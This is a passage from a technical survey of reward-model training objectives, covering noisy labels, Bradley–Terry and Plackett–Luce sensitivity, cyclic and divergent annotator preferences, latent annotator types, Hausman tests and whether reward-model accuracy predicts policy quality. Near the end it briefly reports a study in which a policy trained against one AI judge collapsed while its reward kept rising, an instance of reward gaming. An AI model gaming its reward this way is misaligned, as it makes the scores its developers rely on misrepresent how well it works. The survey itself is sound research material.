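| Standard flip-rate correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Best loss correction | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| Best rival from the filtering group | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the gain came from leaving data out. A version that filtered data without using the meaning of the texts had errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. The benefit was smaller in reinforcement learning, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 72.7% with no correction to 74.5%.

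This design favours filtering over modelling. A fixed cut-off on a rating determines the correct label, so the clean data contain no random upsets, and a label that differs from those of similar responses may well be an error. Comparisons between close responses contain many genuine upsets, so there is little reason to expect the same advantage there.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and weights the training data to suit a chosen target dataset, without determining which labels are wrong. The target dataset therefore has to be trustworthy.

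Annotators may not find many errors when asked to check their own work. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and then justify their choices, but on some trials the justification page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of 200 such swaps. None of these methods deals well with correlated errors either, such as those from an AI judge that prefers whichever response comes first, because the model can learn the pattern and then no longer assign the wrong labels a low probability.

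### One misplaced response in a ranking

One misplaced item in a ranking can affect several comparisons. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an annotator mistakenly ranks D, the worst, first. The pairwise objective then includes three unlikely wins for D, and the gradient raising D's reward has magnitude σ(3) + σ(2) + σ(1) = 2.56. Plackett–Luce includes only one unlikely choice, with a gradient of magnitude 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. If the annotator instead ranks A, the best, last, the pairwise gradient lowering A's reward also has magnitude 2.56. Plackett–Luce then includes three choices in which the annotator passed over A, and their gradient magnitudes add up to 0.64 + 0.84 + 0.95 = 2.44 (before rounding).

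These forces are not directly comparable. The pairwise objective has the sharper peak here, so the same force moves its estimate less. Multiplying the whole gradient by the inverse of the expected curvature gives how far the estimates move. The true gap between A and D is 3, and the last two columns of the table show approximately how much the fitted gap falls when 1% of the rankings contain the error.

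| Error | Force, all pairs | Force, Plackett–Luce | Fall in gap, all pairs | Fall in gap, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response moved to the top | 2.56 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Best response moved to the bottom | 2.56 | 2.44 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Neither objective is more robust to gross errors in general. Plackett–Luce is less sensitive than the pairwise objective to a bad response ranked at the top, but more sensitive to a good one ranked at the bottom, because it treats last place as strong evidence. Annotators who read the top candidates closely and rush through the rest would more often misplace a good response at the bottom, so the pairwise objective would suit their rankings better.

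Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, propose a version of Plackett–Luce that guards against wrong rankings. Its loss is

(1 − ρ) × (loss for the recorded ranking) + ρ × (loss for the worst possible ranking),

where ρ is the share of probability that an imagined adversary may move to other rankings. With K responses there are K! candidates for the worst ranking, but Wu and colleagues proved that it is always the one that lists the responses from lowest to highest current score, so a simple sort finds it.

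When there are only two responses and A wins a share q of the recorded comparisons, with q above one half, the fitted probability that A wins is (1 − ρ)q or 50%, whichever is larger. The method therefore shrinks every gap, and with ρ = 0.10 it treats any pair with a recorded win rate below 56% as a tie. A label that contradicts the model still has its full influence on the fit. The method protects against wrong labels by making the model less confident, as label smoothing does, rather than by ignoring errors.

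Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the trained model's rankings agreed with clean held-out ones. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training rankings | Pairwise | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
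|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Lower response moved to top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Lower response moved to top in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With ρ = 0.05, the method beat ordinary Plackett–Luce in all eight combinations of two model sizes and four kinds of corruption, usually by about 0.01. With ρ = 0.10, it did worse than ordinary Plackett–Luce in seven of the eight. A developer who cannot tune ρ on clean data could easily lose more than the method gains.

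The pairwise method did worst when the top place was wrong in every ranking, as expected from the forces. But it was trained on comparisons of a chosen with a rejected response rather than on all six pairs, so we can't tell from the table which objective handles such errors better. Two other robust methods for pairs did even worse in that case, with τ at −0.06 and −0.02. They guard against a change in the mix of data by giving more weight to examples with a high loss, which are often the mislabeled ones when some labels are wrong.

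### Judging responses one at a time

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question whether a reward model needs correct differences between rewards. For best-of-N sampling, any increasing function of the true reward is enough. They therefore train an ordinary classifier on single responses and use its log-odds as the reward. Each comparison becomes two training examples, one response labelled "won" and the other labelled "lost", with no record of which rival each faced, so the classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a typical rival rather than a particular one.

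Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs, using existing reward models as annotators and best-of-500 sampling as the test. They varied the annotators' error rate from 5% to 38%. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as errors became more common.

This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. The simulated annotators chose the better of two responses with probability σ(β × gap), so errors fell mostly on close pairs. That is a Bradley–Terry model with every reward multiplied by β, so the pairwise fit would converge to the correct order at any error rate in the experiment. The classifier's advantage must come from something else, such as lower variance with 40,000 labels or network settings that happened to suit it. The experiment did not include random flips, which do violate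 Bradley–Terry.

The classifier also gives up a useful property of pairs. Suppose annotators approve or reject each response separately, and the log-odds of approving A are c + r_A, where c is the leniency of that annotator or the general appeal of that prompt. For B they are c + r_B. If exactly one of the two gets approval, the odds that it is A are

exp(c + r_A) / exp(c + r_B) = exp(r_A − r_B).

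The unknown c cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. Wu and colleagues point out that a constant that depends only on the prompt also cancels at every stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking.

Without this cancellation, the analyst has to either estimate a separate c for each prompt or annotator or leave c out. Estimating it can lead to the Neyman–Scott problem, in which maximum likelihood converges to the wrong values for the shared parameters because each new group of data adds its own unknown parameter. With two yes-or-no ratings per prompt and a separate c for each prompt, the fitted gap between A and B converges to twice the true gap.

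Leaving c out can reverse the order of A and B. Suppose A's reward is 0.5 and B's is −0.5, and c is 1.5 for lenient annotators and −1.5 for strict ones. If strict annotators supply 80% of A's ratings and lenient ones supply 80% of B's, annotators approve A 39% of the time and B 61% of the time, although every annotator is more likely to approve A than B. This error can affect reward models trained on separate ratings, like those in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

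Sun and colleagues' classifier avoids part of the problem because its labels come from comparisons, in which an annotator's leniency cancels. Differences between prompts still affect it through the features of the responses. Suppose the true reward gives equal weight to length and accuracy, each measured in units of its standard deviation among responses to one prompt. Because some questions need long answers, length varies three times as much between prompts as within them, measured by variance. Accuracy varies only within prompts. For small reward gaps, a linear classifier would then give length only a quarter of the weight it gives accuracy. It would rank a response that is one unit more accurate above one that is two units longer, although the longer one has the higher true reward. A pairwise model gets the weights right because it uses only the difference in length between two answers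 to the same question. A flexible classifier could learn the usual length for each kind of question, but it would need data to do so.

Comparing responses to different prompts gives up the same cancellation. Such comparisons improved the reward models in Sun and colleagues' simulations, because the pairs tend to have larger gaps and therefore fewer wrong labels. The annotators in those simulations were reward models that score responses to every prompt on one scale, whereas a person would have to decide whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another.

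## When no single reward function fits the judgments

Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 60% of them rank A ≻ B ≻ C and the other 40% rank C ≻ B ≻ A. Then 60% prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. No set of rewards can reproduce all three rates under Bradley–Terry, because the first two imply that A beats C 69% of the time.

The fit still converges to a pseudo-true value, but that value depends on which pairs people compared. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the gap d between neighbours solves σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.2, which sets A's predicted wins equal to its actual wins. The solution is d = 0.27, so A's reward is 0.54 above C's. If nobody compares A with C, each neighbouring gap is ln 1.5 = 0.41, and A's reward is 0.81 above C's.

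| Data and objective | A above B | B above C | A above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, all equally common | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Pairs, A never compared with C | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Pairs, nearly all of them A against C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Whole rankings, Plackett–Luce | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The population is the same in every row, and the rows would still differ with more data. Splitting rankings into pairs does not prevent this, because Xu and Reid's theorem applies only when one set of rewards matches every pair, and no such set exists here. Plackett–Luce does no better, since it gives A and B the same reward even though 60% of annotators prefer A.

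The mix of pairs compared can also decide which response comes first. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the responses get equal rewards. If nobody compares C with A, A gets the highest reward, 1.39 above C's. Leaving out A against B puts B first, and leaving out B against C puts C first.

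### What the fitted rewards measure

When the data are rankings, the pairwise fit matches each response's average rank. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that when the data are separate comparisons and all pairs are equally common, the fit matches each response's average win rate, apart from a small correction for any penalty on large rewards. The fit therefore ranks responses by average win rate. This is essentially the Borda count, a voting rule that scores a candidate by how many rivals the voters place below it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO follows the Borda count too.

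A response can win a majority vote against every other response and still not get the highest reward. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C and 40% rank B ≻ C ≻ A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, but B's average win rate is 70% (40% against A and 100% against C). The fit puts B 0.31 above A, whereas without C in the data it would put A 0.41 above B. B is arguably the better choice, as nobody ranks it last, but the developer may not realise that their fitting method determined that choice.

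Bradley–Terry can also be exactly right for reasons unrelated to quality. Pukdee and colleagues consider datasets where the winning response to each prompt comes from one distribution, p₊, and the losing response comes independently from another, p₋. The odds that y beat y′ are then

[p₊(y) / p₋(y)] ÷ [p₊(y′) / p₋(y′)],

which is a Bradley–Terry model with reward log(p₊/p₋). A developer can arrange this by pairing a strong language model's answers with a weak one's and always recording the strong model as the winner. The fit would be perfect, but the reward would measure how much more likely the strong model was to write a given answer, including any habits of style that have nothing to do with merit. Making each winner by editing the loser breaks the independence, so Bradley–Terry may then be wrong.

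In one simulation, the true win rates did not follow Bradley–Terry. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the fitted rewards and the pseudo-true ones fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the average error in the predicted win rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When Bradley–Terry held, the average error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. They explain the results partly by *connectivity*, which measures how well the compared pairs determine the reward differences that matter in the test. Although its reward gaps were smaller, SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF and 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF. UltraFeedback's own training data gave 82.2%. This evidence is thin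 because the four datasets differ in many other ways, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

### Near-duplicate responses

Adding copies of a response changes the mix of pairs without adding new opinions. In the 60/40 population, a second copy of B raises A's lead over C from 0.54 to 0.61. In the cycle, the second copy puts A 0.34 above C, even though C beats A two thirds of the time, because A usually beats both copies of B and C usually loses to them.

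Language models often write several similar answers to one prompt, so this could happen by accident. Procaccia and colleagues proved that a near-duplicate can shift the standard fit substantially, however similar it is to the original. They weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data, and weight each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. A response and its near-duplicate together get roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In the two examples above, the original rewards return if the copies of B share B's old weight. Unlike the weights for correlated clusters, which mainly affect precision, these weights are meant to change the value the estimate converges to.

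Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely changed the average scores under the weighted fit. The test used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and they say it does not show how common the problem is.

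The method also assumes that similar responses deserve similar rewards. It measures similarity by the distance between the vectors a language model uses to represent the responses. Two answers that differ in a single digit may be very close by that measure, but an annotator would not consider them duplicates if one is right and the other wrong.

Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that suitable weights in the Bradley–Terry loss can also make the fitted ranking respect majority votes between pairs and unanimous preferences, according to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. But when majorities form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them.

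### Richer representations and hidden cycles

A network must give two responses the same reward if it represents them identically. Dong and colleagues study how this interacts with disagreement. The *excess loss* is how much worse a reward model predicts than someone who knew every true win rate, and they split it into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from responses that the network's internal representation does not distinguish. The *agreement cost* comes from win rates that no single set of scores can match.

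In the two-thirds cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Suppose the representation records only one yes-or-no feature, which A and C have and B lacks. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so responses with the feature beat B half the time on average. The cycle no longer shows, and all of the loss is embedding loss. Adding a second feature that distinguishes A from C makes the cycle visible again, and all of the loss becomes agreement cost.

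Dong and colleagues proved lower bounds for the two parts of the excess loss that change in opposite directions as the representation gets richer. In experiments that included joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size, and they conclude that richer representations can increase this loss.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, however, a finer representation can never raise the total loss, because it still allows every reward function that a coarser one allows. In the example with the cycle, the total is the same for both representations, about 0.057 per comparison. Where the total rose in the experiments, something else must have contributed, such as limited data or incomplete training. The split is still useful for diagnosis, because a larger network can reduce the embedding loss but cannot remove a real cycle.

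### Near-certain preferences

The logistic curve can also be wrong, even if all annotators have the same tastes. This matters most when win rates are close to 100%, because a small change in the win rate then corresponds to a large change in reward. In the earlier example, A beats B 99.9% of the time and C beats B 99% of the time. The logistic curve implies that A beats C 91% of the time, but Gaussian errors would imply 78%. In 1,000 comparisons with B, A would lose about once and C about ten times.

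Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give a similar example. In a dataset, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Two reward models trained on it learn slightly different values for A against C, 99.99% and 98.01%. The first then predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

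They also used DPO to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third. The data never compared the first with the third. The model's preference between those two swung from near 0% to near 100% after comparatively small changes in the data, though some of the jumps came where the theory did not predict them.

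*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* argues for whole rankings partly by citing Xu and Kankanhalli's proof that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry. But their theorem measures a different quantity for each model. For Bradley–Terry, it measures how fast the probability of one pairwise result changes with the probability of another, while for Plackett–Luce it measures how fast the probability of one complete ranking changes with that of another. Both models give the same win rates between pairs, so the prediction for A against B would jump from 50% to 99.5% under either. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect steadier rewards from whole rankings.

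Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off between representing near-certain preferences faithfully and weakening them to make the model more stable. Collecting some direct comparisons of A with B would avoid much of the problem, because the prediction would no longer depend on two extreme win rates.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

A developer who knows that annotators differ might want to estimate their average reward. Most preference datasets cannot provide it, because they don't record who gave each label. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average reward of even two annotators from anonymous comparisons.

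For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time overall. If two annotators each prefer A 60% of the time, their average gap is 0.41. The overall rate is also 60% if one annotator has a gap of 10 and almost always chooses A, while the other chooses A 20% of the time, but their average gap is 4.3. With three annotators, the overall rate doesn't even determine the sign of the average gap. If two choose A 90% of the time and the third has a gap of −10, the overall rate is still 60%, but the average gap is −1.9.

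Anonymous labels also conceal why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a 50/50 split could come from two firm camps, from annotators who all waver, or from annotators who have no preference and must pick something. They show that asking the same annotator twice separates firm disagreement from the rest. Let D₁ be the rate at which two different annotators disagree on a pair, and D₂ the rate at which one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. Then

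D₁ − D₂ = τ/2,

where τ measures lasting differences between annotators on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 60/40 population, two random annotators disagree 48% of the time. If everyone repeats their own answers perfectly, τ is 0.96. If everyone instead chooses at random with 60/40 odds, people contradict themselves 48% of the time too, and τ is 0. An option to abstain or declare a tie identifies the forced choices.

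Measuring τ for a single pair takes many labels. Suppose τ lies 0.1 from the threshold at which a developer would treat annotators separately. Under the guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove, classifying the pair correctly with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 repeated judgments and 61,000 single ones. This is a worst-case bound, and a few hundred of each would probably give a useful estimate. Since the formula also holds for averages over pairs, a developer can estimate the average τ by repeating one judgment on each of several hundred pairs. The repeats have to be far enough apart that annotators do not remember their first answers, because a noisy answer repeated from memory would look like a firm opinion.

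Whole rankings can also reveal camps without repeated questions. When there are two opposed camps, B never comes first, and splitting the rankings into pairs discards that evidence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work by Chidambaram and co-authors, who argue that binary comparisons alone may not be enough when annotator groups differ in ways the data do not record, and that developers need richer feedback.

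### Giving annotators their own rewards

Pooling comparisons from annotators with different preferences can produce a model whose outputs please none of them. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their pooled, anonymous comparisons learned to serve lukewarm coffee. Similarly, when one simulated annotator liked short sentences and another liked long ones, a language model trained on their comparisons often wrote sentences of medium length. When all the comparisons came from one annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

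The fuller alternative gives each annotator an unobserved type z and makes the reward depend on it. If annotator i gives m labels, their joint probability is

Lᵢ = ∫ p(z) ∏ⱼ σ(r(winnerⱼ, z) − r(loserⱼ, z)) dz,

where j runs over the labels and p(z) is the assumed distribution of types. All of an annotator's labels sit inside one integral, because each label provides evidence about z and so affects the prediction of the others. With a few discrete types, the integral becomes a short sum. With a continuous z and a neural network for r, it is intractable.

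In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead maximise a lower bound on the likelihood. A second network, the encoder, takes several labels from one annotator and outputs a distribution over z. The reward model then predicts that annotator's labels using draws from this distribution, and a penalty keeps the distribution close to p(z). The dataset must identify which labels came from the same person but needs no other information about the annotators. The table shows how often versions built on GPT-2 predicted the preferred response.

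| Test data | Pooled Bradley–Terry | Latent types |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs where users disagree | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four kinds of user | 53.5% | 61.5% |

These gains would probably be smaller with real annotators. The users were simulated, and Poddar and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed. A pooled model cannot do much better than chance when two equally common types of user always give opposite answers. The latent model also had a few of each user's own answers, which the pooled model could not use.

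Rewards fitted to different types of people can also differ in scale. Someone who answers very consistently gets large gaps between rewards, and someone who wavers gets small ones, so adding their rewards gives the consistent person more influence. Poddar and colleagues also found that different scales made it harder to train a policy for many users. They replaced each reward with the response's average predicted probability of beating other responses for that user. This puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but makes them depend again on which other responses are in the data.

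Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a simpler structure in which each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a small set of shared reward functions. The weights are ordinary parameters, so the likelihood contains no integral. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. However, because each annotator adds parameters, the model can run into the Neyman–Scott problem if most people give only a few labels.

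A developer who fits separate rewards must still decide how to combine them. Freedman has the personal reward models vote on candidate responses by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. Near-duplicates cannot change the result under this rule. In the earlier example, where 60% rank A ≻ B ≻ C and 40% rank B ≻ C ≻ A, instant runoff picks A, whereas the pooled fit picks B. The rule's advantage is that people can inspect it and argue about it. Freedman has tested the system only on simulated annotators, whose values were meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

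### When the account of annotators is wrong

A model with annotator types can be wrong in ways that a pooled model cannot, and these errors can do harm. Suppose half of a population chooses the longer response 65% of the time and the other half chooses it 35% of the time. With eight labels from a new annotator, a model would assign that person to the right half only about 80% of the time. Its predictions of the annotator's choices would then be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a pooled model and 65% for a model given each person's type. The simulated users in the pet data are much easier to classify because they always answer according to type.

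The types may also not exist. If every annotator is indifferent and gives ten labels, about 11% of them will choose the same side at least eight times by chance. A model that fits each person's weights without a penalty would assign these people strong tastes. Poddar and colleagues' penalty partly guards against this, but it pulls everyone towards the assumed distribution p(z). If that assumption is wrong, its effect fades only with many informative labels per person, as in Ogden's counterexample.

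Even lasting differences between annotators may not reflect different values. Someone who always clicks the response on the left will give the same answer each time a comparison is repeated, as long as the page shows the two responses in the same order. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends checking for such artefacts, and excluding or downweighting answers from people who have no real preference, before treating disagreement as a sign of different values. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) builds one such check into its model, which gives each annotator a position-bias term as well as personal departures from the common ranking, but this approach works only for biases the analyst has thought of.

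The types are even harder to recover without annotator identities. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers using anonymous comparisons, but the same approach failed on the sentences. Developers can save an anonymous code for each annotator with almost no effort when they collect the data, but they usually can't reconstruct it afterwards.

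## Choosing an objective for a given dataset

The right objective depends on which assumptions a dataset breaks, and the format of the data rarely settles that. These steps narrow the choice, starting with the ones that need no computing:

1. List what is known about how people made the judgments: who gave each label, how many responses they saw, in what order the page showed them, and whether they could declare a tie.
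2. Decide which part of the model to trust. It may be the win rates between pairs, the whole rankings, or an account of how annotators differ.
3. Check that the outcomes of the judgments did not decide which pairs entered the dataset. If they did, restore the missing pairs or collect fresh labels before going on.
4. Fit the pairwise and the full objective to the same data, tuning the learning rate and penalties separately for each.
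5. Compare the two sets of estimates.
6. Score both fits on the same held-out judgments, which someone has checked carefully.
7. Compare the responses that the two fits select, or the policies they train.

The second step is often enough to choose an objective. Someone who trusts only the pairwise win rates should use every pair, with equal weights within each ranking, and needs the later steps mainly to see what the full likelihood would have added. If the data are separate pairs, there is no ranking to model, so the pairwise objective is already the full likelihood, apart from any annotator effects.

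### Comparing the two estimates

Economists call the fifth step a Hausman test, which Jerry Hausman popularised in 1978. It compares two estimates, one that is efficient if the model is right and one that stays consistent under weaker assumptions. *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987) applied it to rankings by comparing the estimates implied by people's top and bottom choices.

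Let d be the pairwise estimate minus the full-likelihood estimate. If Plackett–Luce is right, d must be uncorrelated with the full-likelihood estimate. Otherwise, adding some multiple of d to that estimate would lower its variance, which is impossible because it is already efficient. The variance of the pairwise estimate is therefore the variance of the full one plus the variance of d, so after n rankings

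Var(d) = (G⁻¹ − I⁻¹)/n.

For rankings of four nearly equal responses, 1/G − 1/I is 0.101. With 400 rankings, the standard error of d is 0.016. A difference of 0.04 would therefore be 2.5 standard errors, which is good evidence against Plackett–Luce but not evidence that the pairwise fit is right. In the population split 60/40 between two opposite rankings, the test would eventually reject Plackett–Luce, but no set of rewards matches the pairwise preferences either.

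The formula fails if the full likelihood ignores clustering, because the full-likelihood estimate is then no longer efficient. For this reason, the manual for the statistics package Stata rules out its Hausman command for clustered or weighted data. Preference data nearly always have clusters, so it is safer to resample whole annotators, refit both objectives each time, and use the spread of d across the refits.

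A neural network's individual parameters have no shared meaning from one training run to the next, so a developer can compare reward gaps on a fixed list of response pairs instead. Two runs of the same objective with different seeds will also disagree, so the difference between objectives has to exceed the difference between seeds. If one model's gaps are all 0.9 times the other's, the two rank responses identically and differ only in scale. Freezing the network and fitting the last layer with each objective restores the exact test, but only for the frozen features.

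The test cannot detect an error that moves both estimates by the same amount. If every annotator favors long responses because the instructions emphasized detail, both fits will assign the same wrong reward to length.

### When bias outweighs variance

Suppose the pairs are unbiased and the full likelihood has bias b because people do not rank as Plackett–Luce says. The mean squared errors are then 1/(nG) for the pairs and 1/(nI) + b² for the full likelihood. They are equal at

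n = (1/G − 1/I)/b².

With fewer rankings the full likelihood is more accurate, and with more the pairs are. This table gives the break-even number at equal rewards.

| Items ranked | b = 0.05 | b = 0.02 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 160 | 630 |
| 4 | 41 | 250 | 1,010 |
| 9 | 74 | 460 | 1,850 |

Here b is the error in a contrast whose squared coefficients add up to 1. The gap between two responses has coefficients 1 and −1, which doubles the variances and therefore the break-even numbers of rankings. A bias of 0.05 in the gap thus breaks even at 81 rankings of four responses.

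Only rankings that bear on the parameter count towards n. For a particular response, that may be one or two rankings, but for something like the reward for length, it is the whole dataset. With 33,000 rankings of four, a bias of 0.002 is enough to favour the pairs. Larger biases are easy to produce. Suppose 5% of annotators belong to two opposed camps, A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ A, and everyone else ranks at random. The full likelihood then puts B about 0.02 above the others. With a bias of that size, the two objectives break even at roughly 300 rankings.

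The pairs may be biased too. If their bias is a, the break-even number becomes

n = (1/G − 1/I)/(b² − a²).

With a = 0.04 and b = 0.05, fitting to pairs takes 113 rankings of four to overtake the full likelihood, instead of 41. If a is at least as large as b, it never does, and more data makes the full likelihood's lead more certain. Kleppe and Oglend found this in their commodity-price simulations, where the bias of the composite estimates did not appear to shrink as they added price data, and the precision of the full likelihood improved faster.

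The Hausman test has little power at the break-even point, where b² equals (1/G − 1/I)/n, the variance of d. The bias there is exactly one standard error of d, so a test at the 5% level detects it only 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes nearly eight times as many rankings, or about 320 rankings of four for b = 0.05. A developer who switches to pairs only after a significant result will often keep the full likelihood too long.

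*Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) studies the choice between a robust estimate and a more efficient one that needs stronger assumptions. In one example, on how newspapers affect voter turnout, the efficient estimate has only 41% of the variance of the robust one. Using a test to choose between the two could give a mean squared error 75% higher than always using the robust estimate. The paper recommends moving the robust estimate towards the efficient one by a limited amount, which in this example is at most 0.64 standard errors of the difference between them. The limit is smaller when the efficient estimate offers a smaller reduction in variance.

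With rankings of four, the full likelihood reduces variance very little, to 94% of that of the pairwise estimate. By the same rule, the compromise would never move the pairwise estimate by more than about 0.16 of its own standard error, so for short rankings it is practically the pairwise fit.

### Scoring both fits on checked judgments

The two objectives use different losses, so the models' validation losses are not comparable. Instead, both models should predict the judgments on the same held-out pairs, preferably pairs of responses like those the final policy will write.

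Accuracy on a shared test set depends only on the pairs where the models disagree. Suppose one model is right 73% of the time and the other 72%, and they disagree on 5% of pairs. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 3,900 independent test pairs. With a separate test set for each model it would take about 31,000 per model. Since the other 95% of pairs cannot change the result, the developer can send just the 200 or so disagreements to careful experts. (Comparing the models' predicted probabilities does need labels on a random sample of all pairs.)

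Checking the test labels matters because noise in them can make the wrong model score better. If flipped training labels shrink the reward gaps a model learns, its predictions will match equally noisy test labels, and a model that has corrected for the flips will look overconfident.

### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

Benchmark accuracy mostly predicts how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by using each to choose among 16 responses, and the average results had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on the benchmark. But those models ranged from poor to excellent, whereas models fitted to the same data with two different objectives may differ in accuracy by a point or less. A correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence about the effect of differences that small.

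The link is much weaker when the reward model trains a policy. *RewardBench 2* also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, starting from a policy that scored 54.1 on a set of tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored similarly, around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly when they had a different starting model than the policy, even if both starting models came from the same base model.

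*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 points, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so these results rule out a near-perfect link but not a useful one.

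According to their theory, some errors do no harm because training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. Ranking two responses below that average in the wrong order therefore hardly matters. An error can even help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a more common one had 0.8, and all others had −1. The policy settled on the common response and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the common response −1 as well, the policy went straight to the best one. A version of accuracy that doesn't penalize errors below the average usually predicted improvement better, though still not well.

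Two reward models can also have equal accuracy for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, the judge behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, against 40% for the other. This is only one pair of judges, but it is a clear reason not to assume that equally accurate reward models will train policies equally well.

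*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that more accurate judges usually trained worse policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with a large reference judge on pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the reference judge gave higher ratings to policies trained by judges that gave only a verdict. The reference judge also gave only verdicts, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. A different judge preferred the policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

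The choice of test set explains part of the disagreement between studies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its personal preference benchmark predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks. Both results favor the papers' own benchmarks, but a test close to the intended use plausibly predicts policy quality better.

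Better probabilities do not guarantee a better policy either. Zhou and Biyik found that several methods differed markedly in how well they predicted held-out preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally well across 12 simulated control tasks.

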